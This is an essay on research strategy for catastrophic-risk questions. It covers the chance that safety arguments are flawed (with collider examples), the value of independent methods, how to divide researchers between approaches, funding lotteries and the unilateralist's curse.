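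Ord and colleagues start their estimate of the chance of a flaw from a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious errors may be higher because many flawed papers escape retraction, but physics may be less prone to error than medicine. One in 1,000 is a reasonable illustration, but nobody has measured the rate for safety reports.

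A flaw can lie in a theory, in a model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

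These three kinds of flaw call for different checks. Someone who repeats the calculations may catch a slip in them but keeps the same theory and model. A team that builds a new model from the same theory may also find a modelling error. Guarding against a mistake in the theory requires an argument that doesn't depend on it. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk objectively and another argue that the danger is real, with the two repeatedly criticising each other.

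### The collider cases

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis used this kind of reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

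The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that the Earth's survival shows such collisions are safe. Survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only ever observe a planet that has survived. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, the few observers left would see much the same thing as people in a safe universe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but by then the collider had already run for five years on the original argument.

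The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised the fear that a tiny black hole might swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have come to rest inside the Earth, which has survived.
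3. If it were stable and had no charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

The third argument probably adds the most, because it relies partly on the ages of real stars and does not depend on black holes evaporating or keeping their charge. It still relies on a theoretical model of how black holes absorb matter.

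### Why a second argument beats a more precise one

The earlier example shows how much a second argument can help. Suppose the second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a billion if either argument is sound and one in 1,000 if both are flawed.

| What the analysts do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Rely on the first argument alone | About 1 in 1 million |
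| Refine the first argument until it gives a risk of one in a trillion | Still about 1 in 1 million |
| Add a second argument with unrelated flaws | About 1 in 500 million |
| Add a second argument that shares a tenth of the first one's flaws | About 1 in 10 million |

Refinement barely helps because it reduces a term that was already negligible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at an Oxford conference. If the first argument's figure were that low instead of one in a trillion, the second row of the table would not change. The last row shows that a small overlap between the two arguments removes most of the benefit, though the second argument is still worth having.

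The least well-supported number in these calculations is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the Geneva collider. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so people would still have whatever other grounds for confidence they had. If those grounds justified a figure of one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in a trillion to the risk, and the report's estimate would stand. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it. This seems right, and such an argument would be a second line of defence.

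Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper and find that even if there were a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

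### When methods agree

Besides using a second method to catch what the first one misses, scientists treat a result as more credible when different methods support it. *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method Bias* (Currie and Avin 2019) gives the example of past surface temperatures, which scientists can estimate from temperatures at different depths in a borehole or from the amount of pollen in old sediment. The borehole estimate depends on knowing how heat rises from the Earth's core, and the pollen estimate on knowing how plants respond to warmth. If both methods point to a cold period that never happened, two unrelated mistakes must have produced the same wrong answer.

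Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors overlap less. Suppose that a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and that two methods each give the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If both methods support the claim and their errors are independent, the probability that it is true rises to 94 per cent (0.8<sup>2</sup> ÷ (0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>)). If half of each method's errors come from a shared cause, the probability rises to about 86 per cent. If the methods always make the same errors, it rises to 80 per cent, the same as with one method.

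Currie and Avin contrast independence with sharpness, meaning how strongly a single piece of evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. A well-controlled experiment can provide very sharp evidence. Where experiments are impossible, as they are for many questions about existential risk, several blunt but independent sources may be the best evidence available. Currie and Avin add that a preference for sharp evidence can mislead policymakers, because a clear laboratory result may not hold in the more complicated world outside.

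Currie and Avin explored the trade-off with a simulation in which some scientists looked for sharp evidence and others for independent evidence. Even in an environment that strongly favoured sharpness, easier publishing standards for the second group kept some of its members in the field. The community then produced 20 per cent less sharpness and 124 per cent more independence, but the amount of independence had been tiny to begin with, and Currie and Avin had no common scale on which to compare the two. The simulation shows that a field might gain a good deal of independence without giving up much sharpness, but not whether this would leave anyone better informed.

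Philosophers disagree about how often scientists can use agreement in this way. Jacob Stegenga has argued that different methods often give conflicting results, and that scientists have no generally accepted way to combine them. Remco Heesen, Liam Kofi Bright and Andrew Zucker offer a partial answer. They use the mathematics of voting to show that a scientist who is unsure which method is best does better to consult several than to commit to one. Their result does not address errors that most of the methods share.

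Shared assumptions can also produce agreement that looks like confirmation. Some engineers proposed testing pairs of programs by running both on thousands of cases and treating every matching answer as correct, which avoids having to calculate the right answers. Knight and Leveson point out that this test cannot detect a mistake that both programs make. Their own experiment had a milder form of the problem, since it would have missed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the program used to judge them. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion.

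For example, biologists reported for more than 30 years that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. Ord and colleagues found that no theoretical paper on black holes at the Geneva collider treated them as a safety hazard, mainly because all the authors assumed that black holes would evaporate. Their agreement depended on a single untested prediction, so it was not independent evidence that the black holes were safe. Giddings and Mangano's later arguments were valuable because they covered the case where that prediction was wrong.

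To judge how much confidence agreement between methods justifies, one has to trace each method back to its data and assumptions. Suppose three teams estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill, one with a computer simulation, one by polling experts and one by comparison with the 1918 influenza. If all three estimates relied on the same animal study for the virus's death rate, they would provide only one piece of evidence about how deadly it is, even if they agreed.

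## The case for concentrating on a few approaches

A second method with unrelated flaws can be more valuable than any refinement of the first, but developing it takes years of work that could have gone into the first. Advocates of concentration think the benefit often doesn't justify diverting that work. Whether they are right depends partly on arithmetic, much of which philosophers have worked out.

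### How to divide a workforce

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist chooses it. But only model-building could have revealed this molecule's structure, so they never find it.

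Kitcher argues that a ruler with complete control of science would do better by looking at how much one more chemist adds to each method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exactly one of two approaches is sound, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each person working on the sound approach has an independent 20 per cent chance of solving the problem, so *n* people succeed with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. Work on the unsound approach never succeeds. The *n*th person to join A then raises the overall chance of success by 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and the *n*th to join B raises it by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

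| Place in the team | Percentage points added on A | Percentage points added on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| 3rd | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| 4th | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 5th | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 6th | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 7th | 3.7 | 1.6 |

A field of up to four people should put everyone on A, since even the fourth person adds 7.2 percentage points there and would add only 6 on B. The fifth should join B. With ten people, the best division is seven on A and three on B, which succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for all ten on A and 67 per cent for an even split.

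So a very small field should concentrate, even when the second approach has a 30 per cent chance of being the right one. But this reason fades as the field grows. For return functions of this shape, Kitcher shows that the best number of people on A is

*N*/2 + ln(*p*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>) / 2*k*

where *N* is the size of the field and *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people (here about 0.22). The second term comes to about 1.9 for any *N*, so A should have roughly four more people than B however large the field is. Twenty people should split 12–8 and a hundred 52–48, although with a hundred people the exact split hardly matters.

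People who disagree about concentration often disagree about the numbers in such a formula. Someone who thinks A has a 95 per cent chance of being sound would keep all ten members of a field on A, while someone who puts the chance at 55 per cent would keep only five there. The model also assumes that everyone will recognise a correct answer. That is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but a team that devised a way to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe might be unable to show that it works.

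In Kitcher's historical example, geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Only a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did. If the geophysical arguments were as strong as they looked, there was no need for half the profession to join them.

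### Whether ambition does the dividing

Kitcher suggests that ambition may help spread scientists across projects, even though no ruler assigns them. If whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone on the successful team has an equal chance of being that person, each member's chance of winning shrinks as the team grows. Eventually somebody does better by moving to the less promising method. If ambition spreads scientists out in this way, funders have less reason to pay for diversity.

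In the example above, this works only in larger fields. Twenty prize-seekers would settle with sixteen on A and four on B, and would succeed 86 per cent of the time. That is much better than the 69 per cent they would get if all worked on A, and not far below the best possible 90 per cent. But ten prize-seekers would all stay on A, because each has a 6.2 per cent chance of the prize there and would have a 6 per cent chance if they moved to B alone.

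*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, extended Kitcher's argument. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however hard later discoverers worked. Strevens argues that this rule allocates researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. A rule that rewarded effort would give nobody a reason to leave a crowded project.

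Safety research often does not meet that condition. A second, independent argument that a particle collider is safe can be very valuable, yet the priority rule gives little credit for it. Felipe Romero makes a similar objection in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). He argues that the rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating one another's studies, and that the case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about how often findings would hold up.

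Ambition may fail to divide a field well for other reasons too. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, points out that these models require every scientist to know what all the others are working on. Strevens himself later examined, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), several ways credit could lead too many people to join one programme. Credit may also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, give the example of James Sakoda, who published a computer model of segregation before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it that now bears Schelling's name. In their model, people who are already well connected can accumulate prestige, which can push the division of labour away from the best one. Funders who want a particular spread of research will probably have to pay for it.

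### When a small team achieves nothing

In the example, the first person on B adds the most because nobody there depends on colleagues. Many projects need a team. If an approach requires a large instrument or a long series of trials, the first few people may accomplish nothing. Suppose neither approach can succeed with fewer than six people, and the earlier formula applies to teams of six or more.

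| Division between A and B | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 people, all on A | 62% |
| 10 people, 7 and 3 | 55% |
| 10 people, 5 and 5 | 0% |
| 12 people, all on A | 65% |
| 12 people, 6 and 6 | 74% |

The even split, which did fairly well before, now achieves nothing. The three people on B in the 7–3 split also contribute nothing. With twelve people, an even split becomes the best choice, so adding one or two researchers can change which policy is best.

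In Kitcher's smoother version, a method's chance of success rises slowly at first, speeds up once the method has a critical mass of workers, and then levels off. If the whole workforce is no larger than one method needs to reach its full potential, everyone should join the better method. If the workforce is large enough for both methods to reach their full potential, it should divide. In between, the answer depends on how much the two methods' prospects differ.

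The best argument for concentration is probably that some research is useful only if it is fully funded. For example, a funder with enough money for one proper vaccine trial gains nothing by half-funding two. This argument applies even when people are very unsure which approach is right.

The argument for concentration applies only to certain kinds of work, though. Building a solution often takes a large team, but finding a flaw in someone else's may not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom needed no laboratory to find the gap in the argument that colliders are safe. A field can therefore put nearly everyone on one solution and still support a few critics, who may be able to work alone.

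A minimum team size also makes it harder for researchers to spread out on their own initiative, since nobody gains by being the first to leave. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. But in the twelve-person case, if six people moved together from A to B, each one's chance of the prize would fall from 5.4 to 3.7 per cent, so they would not move out of ambition alone. Researchers chasing individual credit can also be reluctant to form a large team at all. An article in Scientific American suggests that the priority rule may be undermining the kind of collaboration that produced the Human Genome Project.

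### Deadlines

Wu and O'Connor want science to have more transient diversity, but they also list the harms it can do. The simplest is that people who use a worse option get worse results. A doctor who keeps testing the theory that cigarettes are good for people will injure patients. Medical ethics limits such exploration through the principle of equipoise, under which doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. In other fields, exploring mostly uses up time and money, and the less time remains, the harder it is for the benefits to make up for that loss.

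Suppose that a factory makes 10 million doses of a vaccine a month. A new process would make 15 million, but it has only a one in five chance of working, and the factory would have to stop production for a month to test it. The test would lose 10 million doses, and each month afterwards would bring an average gain of 1 million (1/5 × 5 million). The test is therefore worthwhile only if people will need the vaccine for more than ten months after it. If the factory's managers expect the pandemic to end in half a year, they should keep the current process, even though the new one might be much better.

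Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion about rival theories. Say that theory A is true with probability 0.7 and theory B with probability 0.3. If everyone works on A, the community gains an amount *u*<sub>1</sub> if A is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so the expected gain is 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub>. If the community divides, and both teams are large enough to give their theory a fair chance, it can expect to gain *p* × *u*<sub>2</sub>. Here *p* is the chance that a true theory will overcome its current difficulties, and *u*<sub>2</sub> is the value of settling the dispute this way, which is less than *u*<sub>1</sub> because only some people worked on the right theory from the start. Dividing is better when

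*p* × *u*<sub>2</sub> > 0.4 × *u*<sub>1</sub>

When *p* is 0.8, the community should divide if the slower answer keeps more than half its value. If the evidence favoured A by only 55 to 45, dividing would be worthwhile even if the slower answer kept only an eighth of its value. A community should therefore concentrate when it needs to act at once and one theory is well ahead, but it can accept a long delay when the theories are close.

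A short deadline can also be a reason to work on two approaches at once. If the ten researchers in the first example had time for two equal rounds of work and could switch freely, they could all start on A, then move eight people to B if A had produced nothing by the end of the first round. Their overall chance of success would be about 90 per cent, the highest any plan could achieve. With time for only one round, they would have to assign everyone at once, and would do best to put three people on B from the start.

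A deadline rules out approaches that cannot produce results in time. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within three years has little reason to start a ten-year research programme, however promising it is, while someone who expects them in thirty years might start several. A deadline can also rule out slow ways of reaching agreement, such as the sparse networks in Zollman's model, which Rosenstock and colleagues found could take about a hundred times as long as complete ones. When nobody knows the deadline, a field could reasonably fund some work that would produce results soon and some that would take longer.

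### Exploring less over time

A community can combine exploring and concentrating over time. Decision theorists have found rules that balance the two very precisely for a gambler choosing among several slot machines. These rules can be complicated, but Wu and O'Connor point to simpler ones that work nearly as well. The gambler usually plays the machine with the best record and occasionally tries another, in some versions less and less often. A gambler who follows such a rule can reliably learn which machine is best while spending most turns on good ones.

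A funder could imitate this by spending 20 per cent of its budget on unpromising approaches in the first year and cutting that share by a quarter every year. Over ten years, exploration would take only about 7.5 per cent of the money. But under this schedule exploration would never total more than 80 per cent of one year's budget, however long it continued, so a field that had bad luck early on might never correct its mistake. If the share fell more slowly, to a half of the original 20 per cent in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total would keep growing without limit.

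This compromise gives advocates of concentration most of what they want, and there seems little reason to prefer total concentration where the compromise is available. But it requires that researchers can switch easily between approaches. A laboratory that has bought brain scanners and trained people to use them cannot change direction as freely as a gambler changing machines. Switching is easier in a field such as computer modelling of social behaviour, where starting a new project costs little. Where switching is hard, Wu and O'Connor suggest that a few laboratories should work permanently on the less promising options, protected by long-term grants. They add that it may be fair to compensate these researchers, who are less likely to make the discovery and win the credit.

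### What researchers gain by agreeing

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of what scientists gain when disagreement among them ends, though he also praised disagreement. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that early in the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others regarded electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Because they did not agree on which facts mattered, researchers collected whatever was easy to observe and kept returning to first principles.

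Most electricians then accepted Benjamin Franklin's version of the fluid theory. They could stop arguing about fundamentals and study a few chosen effects in much more detail. They designed special equipment, including far more sensitive detectors of charge, and eventually measured the force between charged objects. Kuhn takes this as support for Francis Bacon's saying that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion".

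Agreement of this kind has at least three benefits for a field with little time. Researchers can build on one another's work without first defending its foundations. They can compare results, which is difficult if one laboratory measures a virus's deadliness in mice and another in ferrets at a different dose. They can also buy equipment and learn skills that are useful for only one approach. Changing approach means starting all of this again, and so Kuhn writes later in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that retooling is "an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it".

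*Social and cognitive diversity in science* (Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "novelty tax" on researchers outside the consensus, because developing and defending a new approach takes more work than contributing to an established one. It also notes that specialists from different disciplines spend time learning to understand one another that they could have used to produce solid results in their own fields. A funder who asks for variety without paying for this extra work and time may get several underdeveloped approaches.

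Kuhn's own history suggests a reply, because the winning theory came out of the variety it replaced. Researchers who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, and so invented the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Franklin's explanation of the jar became the best argument for his theory. If everyone had agreed in 1720 that electricity was a matter of attraction and rebound, they might not have built the jar. Kuhn's account therefore supports agreement only once one approach has clearly outperformed the others. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* may also be an uncertain guide to existential risk, a field that combines many disciplines. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) shows that Kuhn's argument about tradition and innovation rests on assumptions that held for individuals working within isolated disciplines.

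Researchers can also share standards while using different methods. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. Electricians disagreed about this for many years, but both sides used Franklin's theory and soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart. Existential risk researchers could similarly agree on how to report a probability or test a vaccine while using different methods to estimate the probability or develop the vaccine. But a shared standard can lead everyone to make the same error, as Palmer's stain would have done if every ulcer researcher had used it.

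### Disagreement that delays action

Sometimes giving the public an answer matters more than developing another theory. Wu and O'Connor warn that disagreement among scientists can become permanent. If it does, a government that waits for agreement before acting may wait indefinitely.

Some companies have made use of this. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have documented how tobacco interests funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Asbestos does cause lung disease, so such research could be accurate and still mislead the public about cigarettes.

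The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes models of several such strategies. In one by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015), a single member of a network shares only fraudulent evidence for the worse option, which can prevent the others from agreeing on the better one. In their 2017 model, a company influences research without fraud by funding the scientists whose methods already tend to produce the results it likes. In a third, by James Weatherall and colleagues, a propagandist shows policymakers a biased selection of genuine studies.

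A small example shows how diversity of practice helps the company in the 2017 model. Suppose that a chemical is harmful, that method X detects the harm in 80 per cent of studies and method Y in 30 per cent, and that five laboratories use each. If every laboratory does one study, about 55 per cent of the studies find harm. If the company pays the five laboratories that use Y to do three studies each instead of one, the share drops to about 43 per cent. The company can then truthfully tell a regulator that most studies found no harm, without any laboratory having lied or changed its method. If all ten laboratories had used X, the company would have had no laboratories with a less sensitive method to fund.

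But if all ten had used Y, most studies would have missed the harm even without the company's influence. Uniformity protects the public only if the field has settled on the better method, so the example doesn't show that a field should give up its variety. Other remedies interfere less with research. Rolin and colleagues report a proposal to allocate some funding at random, so that companies have less influence over which methods flourish. Regulators could also weigh studies by how sensitive their methods are, instead of counting every study equally.

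It is often hard to tell honest diversity from manufactured doubt. Checking whether individual studies are true will not settle it, because the propagandist in the third model uses only genuine results. Checking whether a view is unpopular will not settle it either. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who was fined after treating ulcers with antibiotics, was right even though his view was very unpopular.

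Looking at how the disagreement is produced and used helps more. One can ask whether somebody with a stake in the answer chose which researchers to fund, and whether they published every result or only the convenient ones. Honest dissenters can usually say what evidence would change their minds, and they tend to develop an alternative that others can test. People who manufacture doubt benefit as long as the question stays open, so they have little reason to do either, and may raise a new objection whenever someone answers the last one. None of these signs is conclusive, since a company may fund good research and an honest scientist may be stubborn.

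A government can avoid some of the problem by separating the decision to act from the decision to stop investigating. For example, it can tax cigarettes on the present evidence while a few laboratories go on studying other causes of lung disease. This makes delay less rewarding for anyone who wants it. Funders still don't have to support every dissenting view forever. Wu and O'Connor see no need to keep promoting disagreement about whether human activity is warming the planet, although people may still disagree about the remedy.

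### When concentration wins

Three of these considerations can each be enough to justify putting almost everyone on one approach:

- One approach is so far ahead that even the last person to join it adds more than the first person would add elsewhere.
- The field has too few people or too little money to give a second approach its minimum team.
- No other approach could produce anything useful before the deadline.

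The case for concentrating on a few approaches is stronger when it is hard to switch between them or when results need to be comparable. These reasons are seldom decisive, because researchers can use the same measurements and still try more than one solution. The need for public action is mainly a reason to agree on a policy, and only sometimes a reason to stop looking for alternatives.

All three conditions might hold during an outbreak of an engineered virus. If there are sixty vaccine specialists, a trial needs forty of them, and one candidate already protects animals, dividing the group in half would be a serious mistake. In a quiet year, when the same specialists want to know which other viruses someone might engineer, none of the conditions is likely to hold. They don't know which method of identifying those viruses is best, one or two people can try a new one, and they have no deadline.

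The first condition is the easiest to misjudge, because people often rely on those who use an approach to estimate how far ahead it is. If all their evidence comes from that approach, it may look better than it is for the same reasons that a second approach would be valuable. A field that concentrates on one approach because it seems far ahead should at least pay someone outside it to check the estimate.

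## One decision-maker or many independent institutions

When a funder chooses an outsider to check an approach it has backed, it may pick someone who shares its assumptions, whereas a second funder might not. This is an argument for a diversity of institutions, which is different from a diversity of methods. Whether many institutions make a field safer depends largely on what each can do without the others' consent.

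### Several funders or one

If a field has only one funder, no other funder can make up for its mistakes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that any funder has a 30 per cent chance of dismissing a good but unorthodox idea. The idea would go unfunded 30 per cent of the time with one funder, but only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3<sup>5</sup>) with five who judge it independently.

Reviewers differ enough for a second opinion to matter. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study that simulated how 2,705 grant applications would have fared with different sets of reviewers. Only 9 per cent were funded every time, and 59 per cent of the 620 that had actually been funded would sometimes have been rejected. Discussion does not solve the problem, because it makes the members of a panel agree more with one another but less with other panels, as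 Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

Existential risk research has depended on a few donors. According to a footnote in *Democratising Risk*, Open Philanthropy had given more than $330 million by December 2021 for work on global catastrophic risks, biosecurity and potential risks from AI, though not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. The 2023 statement on pluralism called for spreading this kind of power more widely.

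But having many institutions does not guarantee variety, because each may prefer to let another do the exploring. Suppose any of ten laboratories could test an unpopular idea. Running the test would take one laboratory three months, and the result would save each of the ten one month. Together they would gain seven months, but the laboratory that ran the test would lose two, so each waits for another to do it.

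Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated this free-rider problem in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016). Their results challenge the common belief that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone, and suggest that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve the results. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Cripps, Keller and Rady found the same problem in an economic model where players could learn from one another's turns on a risky slot machine. Free-riding led to too little experimentation in every equilibrium of the type they studied. Ambition can offset some of this, since scientists get the credit when a long shot they test succeeds. Foundations can free-ride too, if each would rather fund likely successes and learn from the long shots that others fund.

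A single funder responsible for all ten laboratories would count the whole seven months and pay for the test. It could also keep track of everything the field was trying, which individual laboratories often cannot do. Wu and O'Connor therefore think that central funders are well placed to fund diversity deliberately. Companies sometimes do this on a small scale. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention that in 1948 3M began letting its scientists and engineers spend 15 per cent of their time trying to invent anything they liked.

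Separate funders may also be less independent than they look. If they consult the same advisers, or treat a grant from one foundation as a sign of quality, they will tend to reject the same ideas. In the earlier example, if half of each funder's wrongful dismissals came from advice that all five shared, all five would dismiss the good idea at least 15 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a single funder and 0.2 per cent for five independent ones.

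One funder who deliberately supports a range of approaches would probably serve a field better than five who copy one another. But researchers can't rely on having such a funder, and if their only funder is a bad one, they have nowhere else to go. A few independent funders who publish what they support seem safer. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when one funder devotes itself to a topic, others could fund different ones. They would need to know about one another's grants, but they wouldn't need to share reviewers or opinions.

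### Paying for unpopular work

The simplest design is for a funder to reserve part of its budget for approaches that most reviewers rate poorly. Wu and O'Connor would make this part larger when accuracy matters most, and smaller when a field needs a decent answer quickly. The funder has to decide which approaches qualify, and may leave out ones it has never heard of.

Another design is a long grant that keeps a laboratory funded after its approach goes out of fashion. Germany's Max Planck Institutes go further and give each director an unconditional sum every year. They choose a leading researcher first, build the research around that person, and encourage directors to create new fields. Gigerenzer and colleagues judge the model successful on many measures but note that it can support only a few people, and that 250 of the 304 directors in 2021 were men. Directors don't need a panel's approval,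 but someone still has to appoint them, and a bias in those appointments could last for decades.

Funders can also use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, made an early case for this, arguing that panels cannot accurately rank good proposals. The philosopher Shahar Avin, Currie's co-author on method pluralism, argued in detail in 2019 that lotteries protect unconventional work. In some versions, reviewers first fund the few proposals they all consider outstanding. One analysis of NIH grants supports this arrangement, because reviewers' scores had some predictive value for the top 2 per cent of proposals but almost none between there and the top 20 per cent, roughly where the agency has to set its funding cutoff.

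*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that the simplest lotteries, which give every proposal above the threshold the same chance, can fund a weaker proposal and turn down one that is clearly better. A weighted lottery reduces this problem by giving better-rated proposals a higher chance, and Wu and O'Connor think such lotteries might work well.

A more important limitation here is that lotteries can't supply approaches that few people propose. They can only remove a bias among the proposals in the draw. Suppose 100 competent proposals compete for 20 grants, and only five use a neglected method. A fair draw would fund one of the five on average, and about a third of the time it would fund none. A funder who knows that a field needs a particular second method should reserve money for it. A lottery is more useful when nobody can tell which of many unusual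 ideas deserve support.

### What the lottery trials found

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, added a lottery to a scheme for bold research ideas. A jury picked some projects, and the foundation drew others at random from all those the jury had judged fundable. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the scheme then funded projects from more minority subject areas and gave more of its grants to women and early-career researchers. The projects drawn by lottery and those picked by the jury had very similar records of publications, patents and later funding. This is some of the best evidence that a lottery can widen a research portfolio without lowering its quality, although funding a wider range of subjects does not necessarily mean funding more approaches to any one problem.

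The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has allocated its small research grants by lottery since 2022. About 60 per cent of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. Over the first three years, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications per round rose from about 600 to more than 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent. The share going outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85 to 87 per cent. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships that kept ordinary review, and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the change. The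 academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research will turn out. The figures so far cover variety in people and universities, and do not show whether the winners use more varied methods.

A German foundation for higher education held its lottery before peer review. In 2024 it drew 500 of 6,033 short expressions of interest and asked only those applicants for full proposals, from which reviewers chose 152 projects. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this cost 68 per cent less than reviewing full proposals from everyone who would have applied. Women won about 47 per cent of the grants in the two lottery years, compared with 38 per cent in 2022. But in 2022 the foundation had considered applications in the order they arrived, so these figures don't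 show how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

Lotteries also let funders find out what their money achieves, since only chance determines who wins. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers in a New Zealand funding lottery for nearly four years on average and found no clear effect of winning on publications or citations. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The plausible range for publications was from a third fewer to 39 per cent more.

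The strongest recent evidence against leaving decisions to chance comes from Wang, who studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year by taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores, those papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for later citations than papers chosen by lottery. Wang also tested the reasoning behind the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others dislike. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than those chosen by lottery.

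This suggests that average scores are informative even among rejected work, and that a lottery should not include everything a panel turns down. It doesn't refute the case for lotteries among proposals that pass a threshold. Wang could trace citations for only about 70 per cent of the papers, and had no data on how reviewers would use a real ticket. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which golden tickets are meant to find.

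### When one mistake is enough

An idea that nine funders have rejected can still win support from a tenth. This is a great advantage if the idea is an unpopular theory of stomach ulcers, but it is dangerous if the idea is an experiment that could start a pandemic, because the experiment goes ahead unless all ten refuse.

A harmful act becomes more likely when any one of many independent actors can carry it out alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought that a few would do little harm and imported them. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

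Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so at least one will proceed about 65 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful project dangerous. The outcome then depends heavily on the rule for combining their judgements.

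| Rule | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project does not |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Any laboratory can go ahead alone | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any laboratory can stop the project | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
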